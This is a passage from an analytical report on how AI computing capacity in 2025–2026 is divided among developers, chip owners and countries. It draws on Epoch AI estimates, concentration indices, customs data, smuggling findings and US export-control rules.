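"Use" here means that a developer has the chips available, even if some of them are idle. The first version of Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American companies, so the other 62 percent includes the hardware of Chinese developers. It also includes the systems that choose advertisements and posts on social media, the chips of smaller AI companies and other cloud customers, and the chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models. Counting those Microsoft chips as OpenAI's would raise the total for the five by up to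 3 percentage points.

The estimates differ greatly in quality. The one for SpaceXAI is the most reliable, because the company has disclosed how many chips are in its two main sites. These held about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch added a small allowance for rented capacity and other sites. The median in Epoch's documentation is 635,000, slightly higher than in the table. The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's own figure for electrical power.

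Anthropic has published no such figure. Epoch relied on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW. About half of this was probably Amazon's Trainium2, which is less efficient than the newest Nvidia chips, so Epoch used a blended rate:

1,377 MW × 865 H100e per MW ≈ 1.19 million H100e

OpenAI's memo to investors is weak evidence of Anthropic's capacity, since OpenAI had an interest in making its own lead look large. Site data give the memo's figure for Anthropic some support. Epoch estimates that Amazon's sites in Indiana and Mississippi provided Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, and Anthropic also rented many TPUs and Nvidia chips elsewhere. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025, $6.8 billion, was 42 percent of OpenAI's, while the memo puts its power at about three quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late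 in the year, and its chips may have been cheaper, which could explain the difference.

For Google and Meta, Epoch started with the chips that each company had bought, removed those not yet installed, and estimated the share that went to the AI lab:

Google DeepMind: 4.98 million × 0.69 running × 0.46 for the lab ≈ 1.58 million H100e

Meta's lab: 2.31 million × 0.74 running × 0.52 for the lab ≈ 0.89 million H100e

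The estimate for Meta's lab also includes about 0.09 million for rented chips. In both cases the last factor, the lab's share of the company's computing, is the least certain. Google has said that about half of its AI computing serves its cloud business, but that half includes computing for companies that pay to use Google's Gemini models. Epoch guessed that DeepMind accounts for about 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the rest, or 46 percent overall. Meta has said even less about how it divides its chips between its lab and its advertising and recommendation systems, and Epoch calls its estimate of that split "pretty rough".

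These estimates support the finding that OpenAI had more computing power than Anthropic, which also fits with the amounts each had raised. They are not enough to tell whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more computing power.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic rented

OpenAI and Anthropic probably rented their hardware mainly because of the cost of buying it. The TPU deal for Anthropic costs about $34.5 billion for a little more than 1 GW of equipment. At that price, the 1.4 GW that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 would have cost up to $48 billion, more than ten times its revenue of $4.5 billion that year. Its cloud bill, by comparison, was $6.8 billion. Renting also gave Anthropic access to sites where other companies had already secured grid connections and permits, which can take years to get.

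Companies that rent chips also pay for the cloud company's profit. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's cost per H100e is less than half of what renters pay for Nvidia chips in the cloud. Part of the saving comes from Google's cheaper in-house chips, and part from not paying a cloud company's profit.

Interest rates suggest why guarantees have become common. In the TPU deal, the $24 billion tranche that Broadcom guarantees pays 5.75 percent, while $4.5 billion with no guarantee pays 8.5 percent. The gap overstates the value of the guarantee, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. But investors were evidently willing to lend billions on Anthropic's promise to pay, and would lend at a much lower rate if an established company guaranteed the debt.

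### What changed in 2026

Both companies now rent from more suppliers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth but saw revenue and usage grow at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had relied mainly on Amazon and Google, but it added CoreWeave in April and SpaceX in May, and expanded its Amazon agreement to as much as 5 GW. TechRepublic's *Anthropic, SpaceX Deal Boosts Claude Compute and Points to Space-Based AI* reported that nearly 1 GW of that would be available by the end of the year. Anthropic planned to spend about $6 billion on computing in the second quarter.

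OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. It added Amazon as a supplier in February, after signing with Google in 2025.

Ownership has changed much less. In the TPU deal described above, a separate company owns the equipment and Anthropic leases it, although Epoch AI reported early in the year that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs. The lease commits Anthropic for longer than a typical cloud contract with a short notice period.

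SpaceX has changed roles the most. In 2025 xAI was the only leading independent developer that owned most of the hardware it used. Now SpaceX, its parent company, rents capacity to competitors, including Google, which owns more accelerators than any other company. The Google contract covers 110,000 GPUs from October 2026 for $920 million a month. Meta, by contrast, has begun renting capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave in addition to using its own chips.

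OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18 percent of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch has no formal estimate yet for the end of 2026, but a simple calculation gives a rough idea of how that share might change. If both companies quadrupled their computing power in 2026, as OpenAI did in each of the previous two years, and the world's stock tripled, their share would rise to 24 percent. If the world's stock grew only 2.6-fold, as it did in the year to mid-2026, it would rise to 28 percent.

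### What the contracts leave secret

Outsiders rarely know how users divide a site. In Epoch AI's June table, 22 of the 39 working sites had no user listed. Thirteen of these belong to Google, which doesn't say which of its buildings serve DeepMind, its cloud customers or its search engine. Five more sites had two or three users listed, but not how much of the site each one had. Only 12 had a single named user, and at five of those the user also owned the chips. A blank may sometimes mean only that nobody has looked, but many of these arrangements are private contracts.

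The database didn't list even the chip owner for four working sites. One was Nusajaya in Malaysia, among the largest sites in the database, where DayOne runs the buildings.

Prices sometimes allow a guess. SpaceX has not said how much of Colossus 2 Anthropic gets for its $1.25 billion a month. Google's 110,000 GPUs are presumably Blackwell chips such as the GB200, which would make them about 280,000 H100e. If Anthropic pays the same rate:

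$920 million ÷ 280,000 H100e ≈ $3,290 per H100e per month

$1.25 billion ÷ $3,290 ≈ 380,000 H100e

Colossus 1 accounts for about 280,000 of these, which leaves roughly 100,000 at Colossus 2. A smaller contract with the AI company Reflection, at $150 million a month, would cover another 46,000. If all three contracts were in full operation, SpaceX's own developers would have about 1 million of the 1.76 million H100e at the two sites. This estimate depends entirely on assuming equal prices, but Anthropic needed capacity urgently and may have paid more.

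Even if we know which company uses a site, we can't tell how much of it serves the public. OpenAI's even split between inference and research in 2025 and Anthropic's smaller share for inference are company-wide averages. Either company could use a particular building entirely for training one month and mostly for customers the next.

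## How concentrated the capacity is among firms

Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. None of them publishes a full list of its accelerators, so Epoch started from chipmakers' sales and estimated who had bought the chips. It released the results in April 2026 as the AI Chip Owners dataset.

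The dataset credits rented hardware to the company that rents it out, so the chips OpenAI uses at Abilene count as Oracle's. Epoch AI does not apply a strict legal test of ownership, because it aims to show which companies control the chips. For instance, it counts Colossus 2 as SpaceX's, although outside investors own part of it.

### From sales to owners

Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each manufacturer sold. Nvidia regularly reports revenue but rarely unit sales, so Epoch divides the revenue by estimated prices and checks the result against Nvidia's occasional statements about shipments. *AI Chip Sales* describes the Nvidia estimates as the most reliable and those for Amazon's Trainium as the least. Most of the 90 percent intervals run from about two-thirds of the estimate to about 1.5 times the estimate.

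Through 2025, Epoch AI credits every TPU to Google and every Trainium to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign to owners because Nvidia has many customers and doesn't name them when it breaks down its revenue. For most of 2025, it said that "large cloud service providers" accounted for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Meta has no cloud division, so its purchases are not included in that half.

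To split the total among the companies, Epoch relies on outside analysts. Meta is a good example. Bloomberg's analysts estimated in January 2025 that Meta accounted for 9.3 percent of Nvidia's total revenue, and the research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, a little under half as many as Microsoft. Epoch settled on 9.5 percent. Data centers brought in about 88 percent of Nvidia's revenue at the time, so Meta's share of that part was higher:

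9.5% of total revenue ÷ 0.88 ≈ 11% of data center revenue

The analysts' figures end in early 2025, so Epoch used capital spending to check whether Meta was still buying 11 percent of Nvidia's hardware. At that share, Nvidia hardware would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025 than in 2024. That seems wrong, since Meta's spending was growing fast, presumably because of AI. Epoch raised Meta's share to about 13 percent. Meta said in January 2024 that it would buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100's generation) that year, about an eighth of those sold, but it never confirmed that it did.

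Capital spending is a less useful guide for Google and Amazon, which spend heavily on their own chips and, in Amazon's case, on warehouses. Analysts have studied Oracle the least. Epoch estimates that Oracle bought 7 to 8 percent of Nvidia's AI chips in 2025, based mainly on Oracle's capital spending, which was about half of Meta's.

A share of revenue still has to become a share of chips. The largest buyers pay roughly 5 to 10 percent less per server than smaller cloud companies, so they get more chips for each dollar. If they account for a share h of the market and get a discount d, then:

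chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at one half, the result is 1.03 to 1.06, and Epoch raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by that factor.

Epoch needed a separate method to estimate CoreWeave's capacity. CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW of power at the end of 2024, and it has reported its power every quarter since. Epoch converted the added power into chips, using the mix that Nvidia was selling. The total is about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including some chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed. At typical rental prices, the installed chips would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

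Finally, Epoch runs a simulation to measure the uncertainty. A program picks a plausible value for each uncertain number, such as Nvidia's sales or Meta's share of them, and calculates the resulting holdings. After many repetitions, Epoch reports the median and the range that contains the middle 90 percent of results.

### Where the estimates could be wrong

The largest gap in Epoch's ownership data is a group it labels "Other", whose owners it can't list in full. This group had around 17 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, or 3.4 million H100e. That is what remains after subtracting the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave (about 4 percent), SpaceX (about 3 percent) and Chinese companies together (just over 5 percent).

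Sales figures also include chips that are not yet running. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, so the chips may not have reached their final owner yet. Firms that bought heavily late in the year have more chips waiting to start running. Epoch AI estimates that 69 percent of Google's chips were running, which gave Google about 21 percent of the estimated 16 million H100e in operation worldwide, compared with 25 percent of all chips sold. CoreWeave had about 92 percent of its chips running, so its share of working hardware was larger than its share of sales.

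Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips. It also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which it says are far fewer than Google's and Amazon's. Counting the omitted chips would raise the hyperscalers' share slightly.

An Epoch AI newsletter on the same dataset put the five companies' share at about two thirds of the total, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024. The two published versions differ by a few percentage points, but the share rose in both.

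### The five largest owners

The table shows estimated holdings at the end of 2025, out of about 20 million H100e sold worldwide.

| Owner | H100e | Share of world total | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% | TPU, some Nvidia |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17.3% | Nvidia, some AMD |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12.5% | Nvidia and Trainium |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11.5% | Nvidia, some AMD |
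| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5.3% | Nvidia |

Google leads because of its own chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Google's TPUs alone at almost 4 million H100e, more than everything Microsoft owned. Google's lead looks safe, since its 90 percent interval runs from 4.25 to 5.85 million. The order of Amazon and Meta is less certain, because Meta's interval of 1.9 to 2.8 million includes the estimate for Amazon, and Amazon's total depends partly on the weak Trainium figures.

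Epoch's trend stops at December 2025 because the figures for the first quarter of 2026 weren't final. The evidence since then is mixed. Nvidia said its top five customers accounted for slightly over half of data center revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026, and that other buyers had led its growth. Epoch had put the five at over 55 percent for the previous year. If other buyers continued to lead growth, the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's chips would fall.

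Google's supply has grown quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100e, which equals 40 percent of all the computing capacity Google owned nine months earlier. Shilov (2026) reported in August that Google and Microsoft led the industry in purchase commitments (*Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*).

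Some of the new TPUs will belong to the leasing company in the Anthropic deal rather than to Google. That company, which exists for this one contract, is buying more than 1 GW of TPUs, or about 600,000 chips based on Epoch's figures. At 2.3 H100e each, they come to about 1.4 million H100e, more than Oracle owned at the end of 2025. The purchase could make the leasing company one of the world's largest chip owners.

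### The concentration index

The top-five share would be the same whether the five companies were equal or one of them owned almost everything. Economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index instead, which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. It ranges from near zero, for a great many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. For the five hyperscalers alone:

25² + 17.3² + 12.5² + 11.5² + 5.3² ≈ 1,240

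The other owners hold about 28.4 percent of the capacity. If each were tiny, they would add almost nothing to the index. If none is larger than Oracle, they can add at most 28.4 × 5.3, or about 150 points, so the index lies between roughly 1,240 and 1,390. CoreWeave and SpaceX together contribute only about 25 points.

The index depends more on the size of Google's fleet than on how the remainder is divided. The five companies' contribution to the index falls to about 1,150 if Google's fleet is at the bottom of its interval and rises to about 1,350 if it is at the top.

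Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated. US antitrust agencies consider a market between 1,000 and 1,800 moderately concentrated, and chip ownership is in that range on any of these assumptions. An index of 1,240 is about the same as that of a market split equally among eight firms.

A firm's share of the chips owned is not a market share, because antitrust agencies define a market as a set of products that buyers could substitute for one another, and usually measure shares by sales. Meta uses its chips mostly for its own products, so a startup that needs computing power can't choose them instead of Amazon's. A developer whose software is written for Nvidia's chips may not regard TPUs as a close substitute either.

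An index of chip ownership is a poor guide to how much choice customers have, because some owners don't rent out all their chips. A rough index of chips that customers can rent would leave out all of Meta's and the half of Google's that serves its own products. That index would be about 1,130 if all other chips in the world were for rent. If only half of the chips outside the five hyperscalers were for rent, it would be about 1,720, close to the highly concentrated band. Both figures assume that Microsoft and Amazon rent out all their chips, which they don't.

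### Very large sites

Ownership figures could understate concentration if frontier developers need hundreds of thousands of accelerators in one place, because few companies can fill such a site. CoreWeave owned nearly as much computing power as Oracle at the end of 2025, but its total of about 781,000 H100 equivalents was spread over 43 data centers, an average of about 18,000 each. Oracle now has about a million H100 equivalents at Abilene alone.

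Ownership of the largest sites, though, is not much more concentrated than ownership of chips overall. In late November 2026, the five largest sites belonged to five different companies: SpaceX, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft. The last four are hyperscalers, and their sites had 3.4 million of the 4.9 million H100e, or 70 percent. That is almost exactly the share of all chips that the five hyperscalers, including Google, held a year earlier. Google owned the most chips but had no site in the top five, while SpaceX had the largest site but owned only about 3 percent of the world's chips at the end of 2025. *Largest AI Data Center* notes that the record for largest site has also changed hands several times since 2024, among SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

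Five sites can't have more than five owners, so this test is limited. The threshold for a major site is much lower, at 100,000 H100e. That was only half a percent of the world's chips at the end of 2025, so quite a few companies could reach it. Google does seem to have an unusually large number of big sites. At least 13 of the 39 working sites in Epoch's June table were Google's, which is a third of the sites, compared with its quarter of the chips.

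The hyperscalers also control some chips that they don't own. Microsoft accounted for about 67 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. If it controlled the same share of CoreWeave's installed chips, counting those chips as Microsoft's would raise the top-five share by 2 to 3 percentage points.

### Rented chips and advertising

Hyperscalers rent much of their computing to customers. About half of Google's AI computing serves its cloud business, and Oracle's accelerators mainly serve cloud customers, especially OpenAI. Capacity should therefore be less concentrated when counted by user than by owner.

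The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of all the AI computing each company used at the end of 2025, including for search and advertising but excluding what it rented to others. Each share is a percentage of the 16 million H100e that Epoch estimates were running.

| User | H100e in use | Share of running capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.3 million | 14% |
| Meta | 1.8 million | 11% |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 11% |
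| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 7% |
| SpaceX | 0.6 million | 4% |

Together they used about 48 percent, far less than the 71 percent that the top five owners held. The true figure for the five largest users is probably somewhat higher, because Epoch has no estimates for Microsoft and Amazon, which run their own AI products and could each have used more than SpaceX. Even so, control over what the chips run is clearly less concentrated than ownership.

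Advertising makes much less difference. Chips that choose ads and posts aren't serving a frontier model, and Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes such systems. On Epoch's estimates, Meta used about 0.8 million H100e outside its AI lab, and Google about 0.7 million for internal work outside DeepMind. With both amounts removed from the hyperscalers' share and from the world total:

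(11.4 million − 1.6 million) ÷ (16 million − 1.6 million) ≈ 68%

The top-five share falls by only 3 percentage points. The real change would be even smaller, because other companies also use accelerators for recommendations and the calculation doesn't subtract theirs. How Google and Meta split their accelerators between uses is largely guesswork, but doubling the 1.6 million would still leave the top five with about 64 percent.

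### The remaining owners

Neoclouds are probably the largest group after the hyperscalers. Epoch thinks they may own most of the Nvidia hardware it can't assign to a named company. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If so, those 15, which presumably include Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, had less than 852,000 H100e between them, or about a quarter of the unassigned hardware. Dozens of smaller firms, or firms in Asia and the Middle East, would have to hold the rest of the neoclouds' chips.

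SpaceX has grown fastest among the owners whose sites are easy to track. Its two Memphis sites grew from about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025 to 1.76 million in late November 2026. If Epoch's database covers 46 percent of the world's running capacity, their share of the total rose from about 3.5 percent to about 5 percent.

Epoch has found that companies, often local neoclouds, own most "sovereign AI" projects. Nvidia uses the term for projects that foreign governments promote, which brought in about 15 percent of its data center revenue in 2025. National laboratories own large machines for scientific work. Epoch assigns all of AMD's MI300A chips, which AMD designed mainly for such work, to the category "Other".

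Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) names some of these owners. The index, from the publishing arm of an investment firm, lists Nvidia clusters disclosed by their owners or in public records as of July 1, 2026. The table gives examples, counting each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100e.

| Owner or system | Type | Nvidia GPUs | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Cortex | Company | listed in H100e | 66,000 |
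| Mistral, France | AI developer | 13,800 | 35,000 |
| Deutsche Telekom, Munich | Telecom company | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Voltage Park | Neocloud | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| JUPITER, Germany | National supercomputer | 23,536 | 24,000 |
| SoftBank | Telecom and investment company | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Naver Cloud, South Korea | Cloud company | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| E2E Networks, India | Cloud company | 1,024 | 2,600 |

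Most of these owners have enough chips to meet the service threshold if the chips are all at one site, though SoftBank and Naver barely reach it. None has close to 100,000 H100e. Universities usually have far less capacity. Two hundred clusters of 1,000 H100s each would make up 1 percent of the chips sold by the end of 2025.

The index is useful for names, but its totals are too low. It lists about 461,000 Hopper chips in operation, 200,000 of them at Colossus 1. That is about a sixth of the 2.7 million or so Hoppers that Nvidia sold in 2024 alone. The index also lists about 100,000 GB200 and GB300 chips in operation worldwide, no more than the first two buildings at Abilene hold. Tesla reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025, nearly twice the index's figure for its Cortex cluster.

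The index's list of planned systems looks quite different from the current ranking of owners. It counts 100,000 GB200s and GB300s in operation, 309,000 that owners are installing, and 1.66 million that they have only announced. Saudi Arabia's Humain plans up to 600,000, a South Korean national program 260,000, and Argonne National Laboratory in the United States 110,000. If all three are completed, they will have about 2.4 million H100e, roughly what Amazon owned at the end of 2025.

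## How concentrated the capacity is among countries

The United States has received about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, and China has received about 10 percent, including chips it made itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch estimated these shares from customs records and domestic production data, and published them in October 2026 as the AI Chip Imports explorer. By these estimates, capacity is far more concentrated among countries than among firms. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of percentage shares, the United States and China alone contribute nearly 5,300 points (72² + 10²), compared with a total of 1,240 to 1,390 for chip owners.

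The 72 percent refers only to where the chips are. Counting by the owner's home country, or by which governments have legal power over a site, gives different figures.

### Three ways to assign a site to a country

Suppose an American cloud company installs its own Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center and rents some of them to a Chinese firm. The capacity counts as Malaysian by location and American by ownership. All three countries have some legal claim over what happens there.

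*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains such claims with two principles of international law. The territorial principle lets a state regulate what happens within its borders, so Malaysian law applies to the data center. The nationality principle lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies abroad, so the US government can give orders to the cloud company, and the Chinese government can do the same to the cloud company's customer. The US and China both have laws that require their companies to hand over data on request, wherever they store it.

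A legal claim doesn't guarantee control. If Malaysia and the United States gave the cloud company conflicting orders, the outcome would depend on which government could enforce its order, how far the company cooperated, and what the two countries had agreed.

Throughout the AI industry, a country's role can look different depending on whether one counts its companies or the work done on its territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which of them each country's companies and territory account for. Swiss companies appear in nine elements, but Swiss territory appears in only one. Vietnamese companies appear in one, while Vietnamese territory appears in four.

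### Three estimates of location

Two other methods give the United States a share close to Epoch's 72 percent. Xie and colleagues, whose inventory draws on public records of individual facilities, place 9.2 of the 13.8 GW of AI-oriented capacity in 2024 in the United States, or 67 percent. In the list of GPU clusters by Pilz and colleagues, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in March 2025. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) used cluster data through July 2025, and its figures imply a US share of 69 percent.

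| Source | Measure | US | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computing power added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Xie and colleagues | Power capacity of AI-oriented facilities, 2024 | 67% | not given | not given |
| Xie and colleagues | The same in 2030, if plans go ahead | 73% | 5% | 22% |
| Pilz and colleagues | Performance of listed clusters, March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | about 10% |
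| Federal Reserve | Performance of listed clusters, July 2025 | 69% | 18% | 14% |

The last two rows come from the same project, and they presumably differ because the two calculations included different systems. The difference is probably not a real decline, since in the Federal Reserve's figures listed American capacity grew by a quarter between March and July 2025, while Chinese capacity hardly changed from its last recorded level.

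The methods agree partly because the American lead is so large. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, so assigning a million of them to the wrong country changes that country's share by 5 percentage points. An error of that size would greatly change the figure for Japan or France but hardly affect the ranking of the United States.

Inventories and cluster lists could overstate the American share, because they rely on what companies and local governments publish, and permits and announcements are easier to find in the United States than in many other countries. Customs records should have less of this bias, because importers must declare their goods even if they never announce a data center. The customs estimate falls between the other two, so easier access to American information probably explains little of the American lead. However, the three estimates are not fully independent,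 because Epoch AI produced the first and published the cluster list.

Some of the close match is luck, because the inventory measures electrical power and the other two measure computing power. Newer chips do more computing per megawatt, so if the chips in American facilities are generally newer, the United States should have a somewhat larger share of computing power than of electrical power, as it does here.

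The American lead over China is recent, at least among listed clusters. In January 2022, each country had a little under 40 percent of the performance in the Federal Reserve data. Pilz and colleagues found that Britain, Germany and Japan, once leaders in supercomputing, had only marginal shares by 2025. In July 2025, all the listed clusters in the European Union together equaled about 85,000 H100s, less than one major site. Because the list covered only a small part of world capacity, the EU's actual total was probably several times higher.

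Texas, Virginia and Tennessee had 4.8 GW in 2024, more than half of the US total in the inventory by Xie and colleagues. They expect Texas to have 12.1 GW in 2030, a quarter of the world's AI-oriented capacity. The ten largest national markets would then have 93 percent of the world total, and all other countries combined would have about 3.4 GW.

### How customs records become national shares

When a server crosses a border, the importer declares its value and a product code. An analyst can use these records to estimate how much hardware stays in each country:

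hardware that stays ≈ imports − exports + domestic production

The result is in dollars, so the analyst must then estimate how much of it was spent on accelerators and how much computing power that spending bought.

No product code covers only AI hardware. The Federal Reserve added up imports under three codes that include servers, GPUs and their parts. These codes also include ordinary computer equipment, and some AI products fall under other codes. In the first seven months of 2025, worldwide imports under the three codes came to about $322 billion. The United States received 40 percent, and mainland China and Hong Kong received 25 percent. Uncorrected import records would therefore put the United States' share at little more than half of Epoch's estimate, and China's share at two and a half times Epoch's estimate.

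The periods differ, but most of the gap presumably comes from ordinary computer parts and from goods that countries import and then export again. Mexico, for example, received 6 percent of the imports, but it assembles servers and sends about four fifths of its exports under these codes to the United States. An accelerator that enters Mexico may therefore end up in Texas, and adding up imports without subtracting exports would count it twice.

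Countries also classify the same goods differently. In July 2025, American customs recorded $8.9 billion of imports from Taiwan under the main code for servers, while Taiwan recorded $3.9 billion of exports to the United States under that code. Taiwan's figures were higher for two related codes. From April to July, the three codes together totaled $42.7 billion in the American records and $43.0 billion in Taiwan's, a difference of less than 1 percent. Adding related codes together solves much of the problem for trade from Taiwan to the United States.

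Trade records can place servers in the wrong country when a shipment goes unrecorded. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An analyst who used only Malaysia's records would place $3.2 billion of servers in Malaysia that had apparently gone to China.

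Other evidence supports this interpretation. On November 30, 2026, the server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped a server with banned Nvidia chips to Malaysia, and the server was later found in Shanghai, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). False labels hide some shipments even from careful analysts. Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million of AI servers that the sender had declared as electric components and planned to send on to another Asian country, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

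Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million in March 2024 and $3.4 million in March 2023. Malaysia has large data centers, so this growth isn't proof of smuggling. Tom's Hardware noted that the jump could reflect either a growing local industry or more smuggling.

Even a large error in the smuggling estimate would barely change the American share. Epoch estimates that smugglers had taken a median of 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's stock, and the top of the range is about 8 percent. Counting that many chips in China instead of Southeast Asia would greatly change both of their shares. The median is roughly a third of China's total computing power, which suggests that China had about 2 million H100e, or 10 percent of the world total.

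### Who operates the sites abroad

American companies own more of the world's chips than the United States contains. Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX owned about 78 percent at the end of 2025. Even if they owned every accelerator in the United States, they would still own another 6 percent of the world's chips elsewhere. If none of those chips are in China, the seven companies own at least a third of the capacity outside the United States and China. This figure is rough because it comes from comparing estimates from two datasets.

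Richardson and colleagues searched 193 countries for individual data center, supercomputer and computing cloud projects. They used an AI search tool to find candidates, then checked each entry by hand. By the third quarter of 2024, they had found 775 existing or planned projects outside the United States, spread across 123 countries. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there.

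| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, other than Chinese | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| From another foreign country | 12% | close to 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

The American share of investment is much larger than the American share of projects because American companies run the most expensive ones. If investment is proportional to capacity, the average American project has nearly three times the capacity of the average project overall.

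Because some projects have unidentified operators, American companies could account for 48 to 84 percent of all investment and 56 to 81 percent of AI investment. The lower half of each range seems more likely, because Amazon or Microsoft would be easier to identify than a local operator.

The sample has other problems. The standard search question used the phrase "sovereign compute projects", which probably added many government schemes to the sample. Public information on Chinese projects was scarce, so the figures for Chinese operators are probably too low. The data also end before most of the current boom and include plans that companies may have since dropped.

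American and Chinese operators seldom work in the same countries. Twenty-six countries had investment with American operators but no Chinese ones, and eight had the reverse. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both.

An earlier study by Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues, which Richardson and colleagues discuss, mapped the GPUs that public cloud companies offer in each country. The map helps identify countries where customers can rent accelerators, but it is a poor guide to how much computing power a country has, because cloud regions differ so much in size. The study assigned regions to countries by territory, so it would count the American site in Malaysia as Malaysian.

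Sometimes even the owner's nationality is unclear. Bloomberg and The New York Times have reported that Megaspeed International imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, more than any other company in Southeast Asia. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks, found a web of owners behind the company who may have ties to China.

### How far American law reaches

The location and operator figures can be combined for a rough estimate of American jurisdiction. If American companies operate 56 percent of the capacity outside the United States and China, then:

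72% + 0.56 × 18% ≈ 82%

The United States would therefore have a claim based on territory or nationality over about four fifths of the world's AI computing power. The 56 percent is a share of investment in an older sample, but using 48 percent instead would lower the result by only about 1 percentage point.

American export rules extend this reach because they apply to the chips themselves. In guidance issued in May 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere in the world. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, dates the requirement to November 2023. Quartz (2026) reported that the guidance addressed doubts about whether Chinese AI companies could buy such chips through operations in countries like Malaysia.

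Epoch AI said earlier in 2026 that Chinese customers could generally rent cloud computing outside China legally, subject to restrictions on certain uses and customers, so its smuggling estimates exclude this computing. Fortune (2025) described a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, used Nvidia servers there to build AI models, and planned to take the models home. In such cases, every estimate of location counts the chips as Malaysian, although the user is Chinese.

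A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 covers such arrangements. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for buyers and users headquartered in the United States.

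In the Malaysian example, the American cloud company could probably still import its chips without a license, as long as the exporter reported the shipment. But its Chinese customer could trigger the separate license requirement by renting enough computing power. A Malaysian company's supplier would need a license for the same chips, even if the company had no Chinese customers.

Export rules work best before a chip leaves the seller. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and discusses technical methods for checking a chip's location after export. Richardson and colleagues argue that data center operators could help control how installed chips are used by keeping records of who uses them and enforcing rules on customers.

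### Large sites outside the United States and China

Malaysia has the strongest case for an operating site above the major-site threshold. DayOne's Nusajaya site has an estimated 473 MW of IT power. If accelerators used all of it, the site would have about 315,000 H100e if they were H100s, and about 160,000 even if they were A100s. Both figures would still exceed 100,000 if the power estimate were too high by a factor of 1.4.

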